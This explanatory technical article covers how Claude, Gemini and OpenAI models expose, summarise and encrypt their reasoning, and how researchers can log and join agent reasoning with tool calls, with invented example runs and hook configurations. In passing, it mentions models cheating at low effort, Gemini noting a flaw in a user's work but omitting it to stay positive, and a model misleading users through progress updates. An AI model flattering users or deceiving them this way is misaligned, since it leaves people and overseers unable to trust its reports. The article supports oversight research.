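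The effort level also affects more than the reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* says the setting affects every token in a response, and Claude makes fewer and shorter tool calls at lower levels. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide for users of its programming agent, recommends a higher level if Claude skipped a file or failed to run the tests. If Claude cheats more at low effort, the cause could be shorter reasoning or fewer checks. Opus 4.5 can help separate these causes because a researcher can hold its effort level constant and vary only the thinking budget.

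Anthropic tells users that adding "Please think hard before responding" to a prompt encourages Claude to reason and that asking for a direct answer discourages it. Two versions of a test prompt may therefore produce different amounts of reasoning at the same effort level, even if the researcher changed the wording for another reason.

Comparing models is even harder, because the same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. Anthropic warns that this is true of Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, whose levels it calibrated differently. Omitting the setting does not ensure that models run at the same level either, since Opus 5 defaults to `high` and Opus 5.5 to `medium`.

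On some models, researchers cannot run a comparison with thinking turned off. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject requests to turn it off, while Haiku 5.5 accepts them at `high` effort or below. On Sonnet 5.5, users can turn off only the thinking before its first answer or tool call. Turning thinking off removes only the separate reasoning text. Twist and colleagues point out that a model can still compute internally or put similar reasoning in its answer.

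Researchers lost less precision than it may seem when thinking budgets were withdrawn, because budgets on Claude were never exact. *Inverse Scaling* combined them with prompts such as "think harder" and found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length of the reasoning. It grouped runs by requested budget and plotted accuracy against the average reasoning length in each group. The same method works with effort levels, as long as each group includes the runs in which Claude did not reason.

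Researchers can instead leave the settings alone, collect several responses to each question, and compare the longer responses with the shorter ones. *Inverse Scaling* also did this, with five responses per question. This method needs no budget, but it cannot show that length caused a difference. Muennighoff and colleagues generated responses repeatedly until each one fell under a chosen length limit, and accuracy was higher when the limit was lower. They suggest that short traces often came from runs where the model was on the right track from the start, and long ones from runs where it made mistakes and had to backtrack. If so, cutting the long traces short would not have put those runs on the right track.

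One advantage of adaptive thinking for people who study agents is that Claude can reason between tool calls automatically, so the record may contain reasoning from the middle of a run as well as the start. With budgets, Claude did this only if the user turned on interleaved thinking, which some models did not support.

### Missing blocks and longer budgets

An agent log may show a thinking block before one tool call and none before the next. Under adaptive thinking, a missing block usually means that Claude did not reason on that request. Omitted or redacted reasoning would still leave a block in the response, whereas skipped reasoning leaves none under any display setting.

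A block can also be missing for other reasons. On Opus 4.8 and several earlier models, thinking is off unless the user requests it. On models that allow forced tool calls, a forced call comes without a thinking block. If a program switches thinking on or off mid-turn, the server disables thinking for that request without returning an error. The logging software may have failed to save the block. Before treating a missing block as evidence about the model, a researcher should check the settings and the original response, including its `thinking_tokens` count.

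Raising the budget does not reliably produce a fuller record, because the model may finish before using all the tokens it is allowed. In a search test in *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 721 tokens with a budget of 1,000, 653 with a budget of 5,000 and 849 with a budget of 20,000. Its accuracy was 96.1% with the two smaller budgets and 93.9% with the largest.

When a model does write more, the extra text may be repetition, as in the loops that Twist and colleagues found. It may also be useful checking that still omits what the researcher is looking for. For example, a model that takes its answer from a hint can write another 10,000 tokens of correct arithmetic without mentioning the hint. On Claude, the researcher would get a summary of that arithmetic.

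## Summaries and encrypted copies replace the raw text, May 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic began to summarise Claude's longer reasoning, and Google replaced the raw thoughts on its AI Studio website with summaries. OpenAI had hidden its raw reasoning since o1 and by then offered summaries through its API. All three companies also gave programs an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back with tool results. In 2026 Anthropic's new models stopped returning the summary unless the user asked for it.

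### Claude 4 and the 5% figure

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, three months after it chose to show Claude 3.7's raw thinking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, a smaller model would now summarize "lengthy thought processes", but this was needed only about 5% of the time because most thinking was short enough to display in full. Users who wanted the raw text for advanced prompt engineering could ask the sales team about a new Developer Mode.

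The 5% figure is the share of thought processes that needed summarising, not of text, and those were the longest ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 thought processes have 500 tokens each and 5 have 20,000. The 5 long ones would then contain about two thirds of all the reasoning text. They are also likely to come from the hardest tasks, where researchers have the most to learn from the text.

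Anthropic's other descriptions of the change did not mention a threshold. The 22 May 2025 entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) states that Claude 4 models return a summary of the full thinking by default, with the full thinking encrypted in the `signature` field. The documentation Willison quoted at launch added that summaries kept the full benefit of the reasoning "while preventing misuse". That passage did not specify the misuse, though distillation is an obvious candidate.

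These descriptions are compatible if users saw the beginning of each trace in full and a summary of anything past a certain length. Anthropic described the system this way for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and said that it still showed the vast majority of thought processes in full. For Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, Anthropic still notes that the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to invited organisations in April 2026, the summary starts from the first token. By November 2026 Anthropic was telling users that the text they see is never the raw chain of thought.

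This makes old logs hard to interpret. A short thinking block from Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 may well be the raw trace, while a long one is probably part trace and part summary. Both arrived in the same `thinking` field with no label. A rough check is to compare the number of output tokens Anthropic billed with the number in the visible thinking and answer. If the billed number is much larger, some of the text is a summary.

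Anthropic's server also uses the `signature` field to verify that Claude generated the thinking that a user sends back. The field is much longer on Claude 4 and later models than on earlier ones.

### Google's raw thoughts disappear from AI Studio

Google removed Gemini's raw thoughts in two steps, first from the API and then from AI Studio, where developers try out prompts. In a forum thread called *Gemini Thinking 1-21 No Longer Returning Thoughts (API)*, programmers reported that an experimental Gemini model had stopped sending its thoughts, whatever value they gave the `include_thoughts` setting. AI Studio continued to display them. On 20 May 2025, at its I/O conference, Google introduced thought summaries in both places. API users, who had been getting no reasoning, could now read summaries of it, but in AI Studio the summaries replaced the full text.

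AI Studio users were furious, and the opening post of *Massive Regression*, the main complaint thread on Google's developer forum, got 107 likes. Many who replied had used the raw thoughts to find where Gemini had misread an instruction, so that they could correct the prompt. One said the thoughts were more honest than the answers, because the model would note a flaw in the user's work and then leave it out of the reply to stay positive. Another read the thoughts to decide which parts of a long conversation to delete before continuing, since thousands of tokens of failed attempts can distract a model. That user also pointed out that nobody could now check the token count on the bill. Someone else reported that the thinking often disappeared in Chinese conversations.

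Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that raw thoughts were clearly valuable and that restoring them to AI Studio was "something we can explore". He called the summary "purely cosmetic", meaning that Gemini still reasoned in full and Google summarized its thoughts afterwards. Some users had claimed that the answers got worse after the change. Kilpatrick acknowledged complaints about a recent version of Gemini 2.5 Pro but treated them as a separate problem.

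He defended the summaries more firmly for the Gemini app, where he said very few people read the thoughts. He also expected raw thoughts to become "a critical requirement of all AI systems" in the long term, as models did more of their work while reasoning. In a later message in *Massive Regression*, Google promised to warn developers early about such changes. It still defended the summaries as a decision with many pros and cons, and asked for help improving them.

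Google did not bring raw thoughts back to the API. In October 2026 the API still returned only summaries, and users had to turn those on.

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI professor at Arizona State University, doubted that the developers had lost much. He argued in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that most users can't make sense of raw reasoning, and said that DeepSeek-R1 wrote 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. He and his co-authors also pointed to experiments in which models learned to solve problems just as well from false reasoning traces as from carefully prepared ones, as long as the results were correct. A trace may therefore look like a person's working without serving the same purpose.

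That is a good reason to doubt a trace's faithfulness, but the forum users mostly wanted to know whether the model had misunderstood a request, and they could still learn that from an unfaithful trace. Kambhampati also thought summaries would be easier to follow but doubted how well they would reflect what the model did. He compared them to the clean solution a teacher presents to the class after solving the problem with many false starts.

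Kambhampati and several people on the forum noted that hiding the raw text makes distillation harder for competitors. Kilpatrick did not give this as a reason for hiding it.

### OpenAI's summaries and reasoning items

OpenAI's API had returned neither the reasoning nor a summary of it for o1. By May 2025, it could return a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI wrote that it exposed the reasoning only in summarised form "for safety", but did not explain the danger.

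OpenAI packages these in a reasoning item, which comes before the answer or tool call in the response. The item has an ID, a list of summary paragraphs, which is empty unless the user asks for a summary, and, if the user requests it, a field called `encrypted_content`. The summary settings are `auto`, `concise` and `detailed`, but not every model supports all three. According to the OpenAI guide quoted in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, o4-mini supports `detailed`, OpenAI's model for operating a computer supports `concise`, and `auto` selects the most detailed version available. The thread's title suggests that a setting may return nothing even when it appears to be supported, so an empty list does not mean that the model did not reason.

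Even when researchers receive a summary, it can contain little detail. In OpenAI's tutorial, o3 explains the main differences between photosynthesis and cellular respiration. The summary of its reasoning mentions a plan to compare formulas, energy flow, locations and so on, but gives no facts about either process.

Summaries can also differ from the answer. In a user's example from *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, another forum thread, o3-mini introduces itself in under eight words. The two-paragraph summary lists candidate introductions with word counts and gives "I'm ChatAPI: concise, helpful AI friend" as the choice, but the answer was "I'm ChatAPI: your concise, helpful AI." The model may have changed its choice later, or the summariser may have reported it wrongly. OpenAI's specification describes each paragraph as a summary of the reasoning "so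 far", so the summary could easily miss a late change.

The reasoning item also has a `content` field for reasoning in clear text. OpenAI uses it for gpt-oss, its open-weight models.

### Developers that still return the text

Among the large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi still return the full reasoning as readable text. In 2025 VentureBeat suggested that Google's change was an opportunity for open models that show their whole chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. At least one user in the Gemini thread wrote that R1 had become more valuable to them than Gemini.

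### One encrypted block through two requests

OpenAI's tutorial gives a short example of how an encrypted block works. The user asks o3 about the weather in Paris and offers it a weather tool. The program tells OpenAI not to store the conversation and asks for the encrypted reasoning.

1. o3 reasons about the question and calls the weather tool with a latitude and longitude.
2. OpenAI's server encrypts the reasoning and returns two items. One is the tool call. The other is a reasoning item with an empty summary and an `encrypted_content` string that begins `gAAAAABoISQ24`.
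3. The user's program stores both items and runs the tool. (The tutorial skips the real tool and makes up a result of 20 degrees.)
4. The program sends a second request with the original question, the reasoning item, the tool call and the result. It does not change the encrypted string.
5. The server decrypts the string in memory, without writing it to disk, and places the reasoning in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it continues.
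6. o3 answers that it is about 20 °C in Paris. The server discards the decrypted text, and it encrypts any new reasoning before returning it.

The user has stored the reasoning and paid for it, but knows only that o3 called the tool and what it answered.

OpenAI admits that the model would probably manage this question without its earlier reasoning. On SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, OpenAI found that including the reasoning items improved results by about 3%, though its tutorial gives few details. If that figure is typical, a model that loses the encrypted block does somewhat worse on a long task but still works.

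Models differ in how long they can use their earlier reasoning. With o3 and o4-mini, the server ignores reasoning from earlier turns once the user asks a new question. Anthropic used to do the same, but models such as Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors keep the thinking from all previous turns. Claude can therefore use reasoning from much earlier in a long conversation, even though the user was never able to read it. The user also pays for that reasoning again, as input.

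The three companies' encrypted fields have the same basic purpose, but the rules differ.

| | Anthropic: `signature` | OpenAI: `encrypted_content` | Google: thought signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text next to it | A summary or an empty field, depending on the display setting | A summary if the user asks for one, otherwise an empty list | A summary if the user asks for one, though it may be blank |
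| When the user gets it | With every thinking block | On request, if OpenAI is not storing the response | With every step of reasoning |
| What the user must return | All thinking blocks from a turn with tool calls, unmodified | The reasoning items from a turn with tool calls | All thought blocks, unmodified, unless Google's server stores the conversation |
| If it is missing | Claude lacks the reasoning behind its tool call, and the server may turn thinking off for that request | The model lacks its earlier reasoning, which cost about 3% on SWE-bench | The model lacks what it needs to continue its reasoning |
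| If the user alters it | It can fail the server's check that Claude wrote the block | OpenAI's tutorial specifies no penalty | Google forbids changes but its guide specifies no penalty |

On Anthropic's newest models, changing the instructions or an earlier message can also invalidate the thinking blocks that follow, under rules the company introduced in September 2026.

OpenAI's users have to choose between a stored conversation and an encrypted copy. *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses* describes a programmer who tried to get both and received the error "Encrypted content cannot be requested for persisted responses". The programmer wanted the copy to move a conversation to another project or resume it after 30 days.

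The server does not need the summary back. The programmer who posted *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?* suspected that the summary was only for people. The specification quoted in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)* supports this, since it requires a list of summaries but allows the list to be empty. Anthropic's server likewise ignores any text a user puts in the empty field of an omitted block and rebuilds the original thinking from the signature.

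As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether the readable and encrypted parts of a log match. If someone rewrites a summary before giving a researcher the transcript, the researcher cannot decrypt the block to compare. The user who posted the OpenAI specification asked whether another organisation could reuse their encrypted block. Such reuse became a serious security problem in 2026.

### Anthropic makes the summary optional

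On 16 March 2026 Anthropic added a `display` field that let users leave the thinking text out of a response. When a program streams a response, receiving it piece by piece, the answer starts sooner if the server doesn't have to send the thinking first.

Leaving the text out soon became the default for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 (released in April 2026) and every Claude 5 model. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models still return a summary by default.

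That is reasonable for a product that never shows the thinking to its customers, but it can leave a log without summaries. Suppose a company has recorded Claude's summaries for months with Opus 4.6 and never set `display`. If it switches to Opus 4.7, its program receives valid thinking blocks with no summary text, and no error alerts the company. It cannot later turn the encrypted copies it saved into summaries.

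By late 2026 there were three display settings:

- `summarized` returns a summary of the reasoning.
- `omitted` returns an empty `thinking` field and the encrypted copy.
- `updates`, a beta feature from 1 September 2026, hides the reasoning but returns short progress notes that some Claude models write between tool calls.

Anthropic illustrates the last of these with a programming task. A login test fails after the software has been running for an hour, and the user asks Claude to find and fix the cause. Claude has just received a tool result and is about to edit `auth.py`. Its response has a reasoning block, a progress-update block and a tool call. The table shows this step under each setting. Anthropic did not publish a summary of the reasoning block, so the one here is invented. The "token" is a login credential, not a unit of text.

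| Part of the response | `omitted` | `updates` | `summarized` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning block | Empty | Empty | "The failure starts when the login expires. The retry code may be reusing the old token, so check that first." |
| Progress update | Empty | "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token", and a note that Claude is editing `auth.py` | The same text as under `updates` |
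| Tool call | Edit to `auth.py` | Edit to `auth.py` | Edit to `auth.py` |
| Encrypted copies | One for each block | One for each block | One for each block |

Someone who investigates this run can see the edit under any setting. With `omitted`, they have to infer the reason for it from the code and the earlier tool results. With `updates`, they also have Claude's stated diagnosis. Only `summarized` might show that Claude considered another explanation, if the summariser included it.

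None of the settings returns the raw trace, and asking for it in the prompt may not work either. On Fable 5 and several later models, Claude's server may refuse a request to include the internal reasoning in the answer, labeling the refusal `reasoning_extraction`. In 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to o1 users who made similar requests.

### Who writes the summary, and who the updates are for

A separate model summarizes Claude's reasoning as Claude generates it, so the summary can appear while Claude is still thinking. When the program sends the thinking block back, Claude gets its full reasoning from the encrypted copy. Anthropic says the summaries preserve the key ideas, but a user can't check this for a particular response.

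Claude writes progress updates for the person watching the agent, to report what it has found and what it will do next. Anthropic returns them in blocks of type `thinking`, so they are easy to mistake for reasoning.

Any thinking block with text in it is a progress update under `updates`, but under `summarized` the format doesn't distinguish progress updates from reasoning. A progress update always comes immediately before a tool call, but Claude can skip the update, so the block before a call may be reasoning instead. A researcher who collects every thinking block from a `summarized` log will get a mixture of paraphrased reasoning and messages that Claude wrote for an audience. This matters in a study of deception, for example, because a model that wanted to mislead the user would have a reason to do so in the updates.

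Even the updates that users see are summaries of Claude's notes, usually a sentence or two long. The encrypted copy contains the full note, which Anthropic bills for and gives back to Claude in the next request.

The updates are also an incomplete record of an agent run. Claude writes at most one before each tool call, and fewer in long chains of tool calls and at higher effort levels. Long, difficult runs may therefore have the fewest updates for their length. If a response reaches a token limit soon after a tool call, the last update may be a fixed notice that this part of the response was interrupted. The server inserts this notice in place of the unfinished work, so it should not count as Claude's writing.

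The `between_tools` option turns off Sonnet 5.5's initial thinking, but the model still returns progress updates with readable text. A log of such a run can contain several readable thinking blocks but no record of the model's reasoning.

### Redacted, omitted and summarised thinking

People often use these three terms interchangeably, and the companies have added to the confusion. AWS wrote that Claude 4 "redacts and encrypts" all its thinking, but Anthropic uses "redacted" only for something else.

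**Redacted thinking** is reasoning that a safety system has flagged. It has its own block type, `redacted_thinking`, and the display setting does not control it.

**Omitted thinking** is ordinary reasoning that the user doesn't receive as text, either because they turned the text off or because it is off by default for that model and they didn't request it. The block has the usual type, `thinking`, with an empty text field and an encrypted signature.

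**Summarised thinking** uses the same type of block and the same kind of signature as omitted thinking, but its text field contains another model's summary of the reasoning.

In all three cases, Claude can use the full reasoning when the program returns the block. A researcher can avoid omitted text in future runs by changing a setting, but no display setting will reveal a passage that safety systems redacted. Someone who counted every empty block as a redaction would wrongly conclude that safety systems had flagged all of Opus 4.7's thinking, when the program had only used the default setting, which omits the text.

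## How reasoning is recorded during agent runs

An agent run can take hundreds of API responses, with tool calls and results between them. The reasoning in those responses, whether summarised, empty or encrypted, is lost unless a program saves it. Several programs handle each response between the developer's server and the user's disk, and any of them can record it. Their records contain different information, so researchers often have to combine two to connect an action with the reasoning before it.

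With interleaved thinking, a model also reasons between tool calls, so the order of entries in the log matters. Someone reading the log needs to know whether the model doubted a test before or after editing it. Anthropic says that on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, reasoning between tool calls always appears in thinking blocks. This suggests that some other models may put part of that reasoning in their ordinary text, which a log of only thinking blocks would omit.

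### Places to make a record

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| API response | Every block the developer returns, with the model name and token counts | What the tools did on the user's computer |
| Stream | The same blocks in pieces, with their timing | The rest of a block if the connection fails |
| Proxy between the program and the API | Requests and responses from every program that uses the proxy | Fields that the proxy drops or converts |
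| Session file of the agent program | Messages, thinking blocks, tool calls and results, in order | Some settings |
| Hook | Each tool call and its result as they happen | Reasoning |
| Telemetry | Durations, costs and token counts | Reasoning, and by default most other text |
| Log of an evaluation framework | Each response, plus the task and the score | Anything the API response lacked |

The API response sets the limit for all the others. If it has an empty thinking field, no record made later can fill it.

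A program that streams a response gets each thinking block in pieces. Anthropic's server opens the block with empty text and signature fields, sends the text bit by bit, and then sends the signature, which contains the encrypted copy of the reasoning, in one piece just before closing the block. If the connection fails midway, the log may have only part of the summary and no encrypted copy. If the thinking text is omitted, a logger that saves only text pieces records nothing, because the signature arrives as a different type of event. Anthropic advises programmers to use Anthropic's software library to reassemble the blocks.

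A proxy is a server that passes requests from a program to an API, often so that one program can use several companies' models. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes how its proxy returns these models' reasoning in the field `reasoning_content`. This field holds the raw trace for DeepSeek's models but a summary for Claude, so a researcher who compares the lengths of the two would be comparing a full text with a shortened one.

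For Claude, LiteLLM adds a second field, `thinking_blocks`, which keeps the signatures. Programs that expect OpenAI's format, such as LibreChat and Open WebUI, ignore this field and leave the blocks out of their next request. According to LiteLLM, Anthropic's server then rejects the request. This fits Anthropic's rule that the latest Claude turn must start with a thinking block when a thinking budget is used. Adaptive thinking has no such rule, so on newer models the blocks may disappear without an error.

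LiteLLM has a setting that prevents the error by turning thinking off for that turn. The run continues, and the log shows a tool call with no reasoning before it, just as it would if thinking had been on and Claude had produced no reasoning. Like Nette's library, LiteLLM can also change the effort level. It records both the requested level and the level it sent, but only in its own log and only if the operator has turned on detailed logging.

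Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can export telemetry (data about its own operation) in the format of OpenTelemetry, an open standard. The exported events leave out prompts, answers and tool inputs by default, according to Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation of an open-source tool that reads Claude Code's records. Users can choose to include tool inputs, but no setting adds reasoning to the events. The events do include the duration and cost of each request, which Claude Code's session files lack.

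Claude Code can also save the full body of every request and response, except for the reasoning text, which it removes from these copies too. They are the best record of what the program sent, including its instructions to the model, the tool descriptions and the thinking settings. The copies are large because every request repeats the conversation so far. In a six-turn test by Apache SkyWalking, they took up 1.7 MB, compared with about 0.7 MB for the session files.

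### Claude Code's session files

Claude Code saves each session as a file in a folder under `~/.claude/projects/`. Each line of the file is an object in JSON, a common text format for structured data. meksys-dev's *JSONL Transcript Schema* shows lines with a type, a message, an ID and a time. Messages from Claude contain the same kinds of blocks as the API response.

Apache SkyWalking examined about 3,000 of these files from one developer's computer. Its first pass found 2,604 files with thinking blocks, and the text was empty in all but one. That file held 31 readable blocks from Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been working on part of a larger task. Eleven similar agents in the same session ran on Claude Opus 5 and left no readable reasoning. Of the 1.1 GB SkyWalking measured, encrypted signatures made up 146.4 MB and readable reasoning only 0.1 MB. A captured request showed that the text was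 missing because Claude Code had requested omitted thinking.

These figures come from one machine, and a developer who used older models would have more text. But others have found the same thing. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his logs to read Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. He advises readers to consider this before promising anyone an audit trail.

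The files also give some evidence on whether recent models still return `redacted_thinking` blocks. In its last pass, SkyWalking counted 60,382 thinking blocks and no redacted ones, but one developer's programming work may rarely involve the subjects that Anthropic's safety systems flag.

In these files, Claude Code splits a response over several lines, about two on average, and may put a tool result between them. The lines of one response share a message ID. Apache SkyWalking recommends grouping lines by that ID and keeping them in file order, because the timestamps are sometimes out of order. Each line also links to an earlier one, but these links fork when Claude calls several tools at once. When SkyWalking rebuilt the conversation by following the links backwards, 39% of the requests it reconstructed contained a tool call without its result.

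SkyWalking found that Claude Code's main session file repeats a response's final token count on every line of that response. Pearce, in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, suggests calculating a session's total by adding up the counts on Claude's lines, but this gave totals about 2.2 times too high on SkyWalking's data. Counting each response once avoids the problem.

Claude Code also deletes session transcripts. The developer's prompt history listed 345 sessions, but the transcripts for 330 of them were already gone. Copying transcripts soon after each run keeps them available for later study.

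### What a hook receives

A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a fixed point. Claude Code passes it a description of what is happening, and the hook can save the description, change what happens next, or do nothing. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events that can trigger a hook. These are the most useful ones for recording a run:

| Event | When it fires | What it adds to a record |
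|---|---|---|
| `SessionStart` | A session begins or resumes | Sometimes the model's name |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | The tool and its input |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call succeeds | The result and how long the tool ran |
| `PostToolUseFailure` | After a tool call fails | The error |
| `SubagentStop` | A sub-agent finishes | The path of the sub-agent's own transcript |
| `PreCompact` | Before Claude Code shortens the conversation | The point where earlier detail leaves the model's context |
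| `PostModelSwitch` | After the model changes | The old and new models |
| `Stop` | Claude finishes responding | Claude's final message |
| `StopFailure` | An API error ends the turn | The type of error |

Every hook receives the session ID and the path to the session's transcript. A hook that runs on a tool call also receives the effort level, the tool's name, its complete input and an ID for the call.

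None of Claude Code's 33 hook events fires when Claude reasons. The closest is `MessageDisplay`, which passes on text that Claude writes to the user. A hook gets tool calls directly because Claude Code has to read them to carry them out, but Claude Code only stores thinking blocks and sends them back. To get the reasoning, a hook has to open the transcript.

The transcript may be missing the newest messages when the hook runs, because Claude Code writes the file separately from running the conversation. Anthropic warns that even at the end of a turn, the file may lack Claude's final message, and passes that message to the `Stop` hook directly. The hook gets no similar field for the reasoning, so a researcher should wait and read the file later.

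Hooks can also miss or misreport actions. If the user mentions a file in a prompt with `@`, Claude Code inserts its contents without a tool call, so no tool hook runs. A command that ends with an error triggers `PostToolUseFailure` instead of `PostToolUse`, so a logger that uses only `PostToolUse` would miss every failed test. `PreToolUse` fires even for calls that Claude Code then refuses to carry out, so it does not prove that the call ran. `Stop` does not fire if the user interrupts Claude.

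Other hooks can alter a call or its result. A security hook might rewrite a command before it runs, or remove a password from the output before Claude receives it. A log could then contain a command that never ran or a result that Claude never received. The `PostToolBatch` event, which fires after a group of parallel calls, provides the results as Claude receives them.

### A three-step repair, recorded

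The complete run below extends Anthropic's example of a login test that fails after an hour. Suppose Claude Opus 5 fixes the fault with three tool calls, which read `auth.py`, edit it and run the test again. The IDs, results and reasoning are invented. Opus 5 does not write progress updates, so every thinking block in this run is reasoning.

The user first tells Claude Code to run the same script before and after every tool call and at the end of the turn:

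```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{"hooks": [{"type": "command", "command": "/home/user/record.sh"}]}],
    "PostToolUse": [{"hooks": [{"type": "command", "command": "/home/user/record.sh"}]}],
    "PostToolUseFailure": [{"hooks": [{"type": "command", "command": "/home/user/record.sh"}]}],
    "Stop": [{"hooks": [{"type": "command", "command": "/home/user/record.sh"}]}]
  }
}
```

The script adds the time to whatever it receives and appends the result to a file:

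```bash
#!/bin/bash
jq -c '. + {received: now}' >> "$HOME/hook-log.jsonl"
exit 0
```

The last line is there because Claude Code blocks the tool call on an exit code of 2. Without that line, a logging error could change the run.

All three calls succeed, so the script runs seven times, twice for each call and once at the end. Before the edit it receives this (shortened):

```json
{
  "session_id": "s-481",
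  "prompt_id": "p-07",
  "transcript_path": "/home/user/.claude/projects/app/s-481.jsonl",
  "effort": {"level": "high"},
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": {
    "file_path": "/home/user/app/auth.py",
    "old_string": "retry(request, token)",
    "new_string": "retry(request, refresh(token))"
  },
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_B"
}
```

This shows exactly what Claude asked to change, but not why. The session file has two lines for the same response, also shortened here:

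```json
{"type": "assistant", "message": {"id": "msg_2", "model": "claude-opus-5", "content": [{"type": "thinking", "thinking": "", "signature": "EqMB..."}]}}
{"type": "assistant", "message": {"id": "msg_2", "model": "claude-opus-5", "content": [{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_B", "name": "Edit", "input": {}}]}}
```

After the run, a second program joins the two files:

1. It takes the call ID, `toolu_B`, from the hook log.
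2. It finds the line in the session file that has a tool call with that ID, and reads the message ID, `msg_2`.
3. It collects every line with the message ID `msg_2`, in file order.
4. It keeps the thinking and redacted blocks that come before the tool call.
5. It attaches them to the call and its result.

If a call ID from the hook log is missing from the session file, the program tries again later. Call IDs reliably matched calls with results in the files that SkyWalking examined. After SkyWalking removed duplicate lines, each of about 103,500 IDs had exactly one result.

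The third column of the table shows what the session file would contain if Claude Code had requested summaries of the thinking. The fourth shows what it would contain with the thinking omitted, which is the setting Claude Code requested in SkyWalking's capture.

| Step | Action and result | Reasoning, with summaries on | Reasoning, with thinking omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads `auth.py`, 84 lines | "The test fails after an hour, which is how long a login lasts. Check how retries get their token." | Empty text, 712-character signature |
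| 2 | Edits the retry code in `auth.py`, succeeds | "Retries reuse the old token. Refreshing it before every request would also work but would slow them all down. Change only the retry." | Empty text, 1,180-character signature |
| 3 | Runs the login test, which passes | No block | No block |
| End | Tells the user that retries now refresh the token | No block | No block |

Both versions show that Claude reasoned before the first two calls and apparently not before the third. Only the version with summaries shows that Claude considered another repair and why it rejected that one. If the software later turned out to need a fresh token for every request, someone reviewing the version without summaries could not tell whether Claude had overlooked this possibility or considered and rejected it.

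Matching reasoning to tool calls is harder when Claude calls several tools in one response. The Apache SkyWalking project found responses with as many as 16 calls. A thinking block at the start of such a response may concern all the calls or just one, so the record should attach it to the response. Copying it to every call would make it look as if Claude had reasoned separately about each one.

### Other agent programs and research tools

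An agent program can log only what its model's API returns, so much the same limits apply to other agents' records as to Claude Code's. OpenAI's programming agent Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can save at most a summary and an encrypted copy of each piece of reasoning. Researchers can infer less from a missing encrypted copy in a Codex log than in a Claude Code log, because OpenAI's API returns one only on request.

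With an open-weight model, the log can contain the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells people who run these models where to put the raw text. One API format has a field for it called `reasoning`. In the other, a reasoning item can hold both a summary for the user and the raw text for researchers, which would make the two easy to compare. OpenAI recommends hiding the raw text from end users because it might contain harmful material or reveal the developer's instructions.

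A gpt-oss log can still be missing reasoning, because OpenAI tells operators to drop the reasoning from later prompts once the model has given a final answer. As with DeepSeek's early API, someone who saves only the last request of a conversation will have the answers without most of the reasoning. OpenAI makes streamed reasoning easier to save by repeating the full text of each passage in the event that ends it.

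Researchers who test models often use an evaluation framework, such as Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute. The framework sends the requests itself, so it can save each response as it arrives, along with the exact settings, and researchers don't have to reconstruct the run from an agent program's files. They can analyse the transcripts afterwards with a tool such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has published transcripts of its tests. If the API returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, the log will contain only that summary, so anyone who publishes a transcript needs to tell readers whether it contains the full reasoning or a summary.

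Willison wrote a tool that turns Claude Code's session files into web pages. *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* explains that the tool can also publish them with one extra option. The pages are much easier to read and share than the original file of a long run. People who share the original file also share its encrypted blocks, which became a privacy risk when the encryption failed in 2026.

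Apache SkyWalking's tool converts session files to its own format and marks each thinking block as available, unavailable or redacted. These labels keep readers from taking an empty block as a sign that the model did no reasoning. However, "available" covers both raw traces and summaries. The tool also discards the signatures, which nobody outside Anthropic is meant to read, but records their size. This saves a lot of space and keeps the only property of the signatures that outsiders can measure, which an analysis of 6,852 session files relied on in 2026. Without the signatures, though, Claude could not continue the conversation from the converted file with its reasoning intact.

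### Faults that spoil a record

Some faults come from the program that reads the log, such as a filter that drops redacted blocks. Pearce describes a program that expects one piece of text per line and loses the tool call on the same line. Such mistakes are easy to miss in testing. Lines with more than one block were rare in SkyWalking's files, but when one of Claude's lines had several blocks, a tool call usually came after the first.

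Programs can also lose what the user wrote. If someone types a message while Claude is working, Claude Code may store it as an attachment instead of an ordinary message. In one of SkyWalking's passes, a third of what people had typed was stored only as attachments. If a user writes "leave the database alone" halfway through a run and Claude changes its plan, a researcher who doesn't see the attachment might credit the change to Claude's own caution.

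In **compaction**, Claude Code replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary to free up space. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* suggests using a `PreCompact` hook to back up the transcript first, since the summary loses details. In the versions that SkyWalking studied, Claude Code only ever added lines to a session file, so the older messages stayed in the file, followed by a marker. A program that saves only the current conversation would lose those older messages.

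If Claude repeats a mistake after the marker, compaction may have removed the message that corrected it from Claude's context. Claude Code sometimes wrote a second copy of earlier lines just before the marker. SkyWalking found 1,533 duplicated lines and recommends keeping the first copy, because the second often had less of the tool output.

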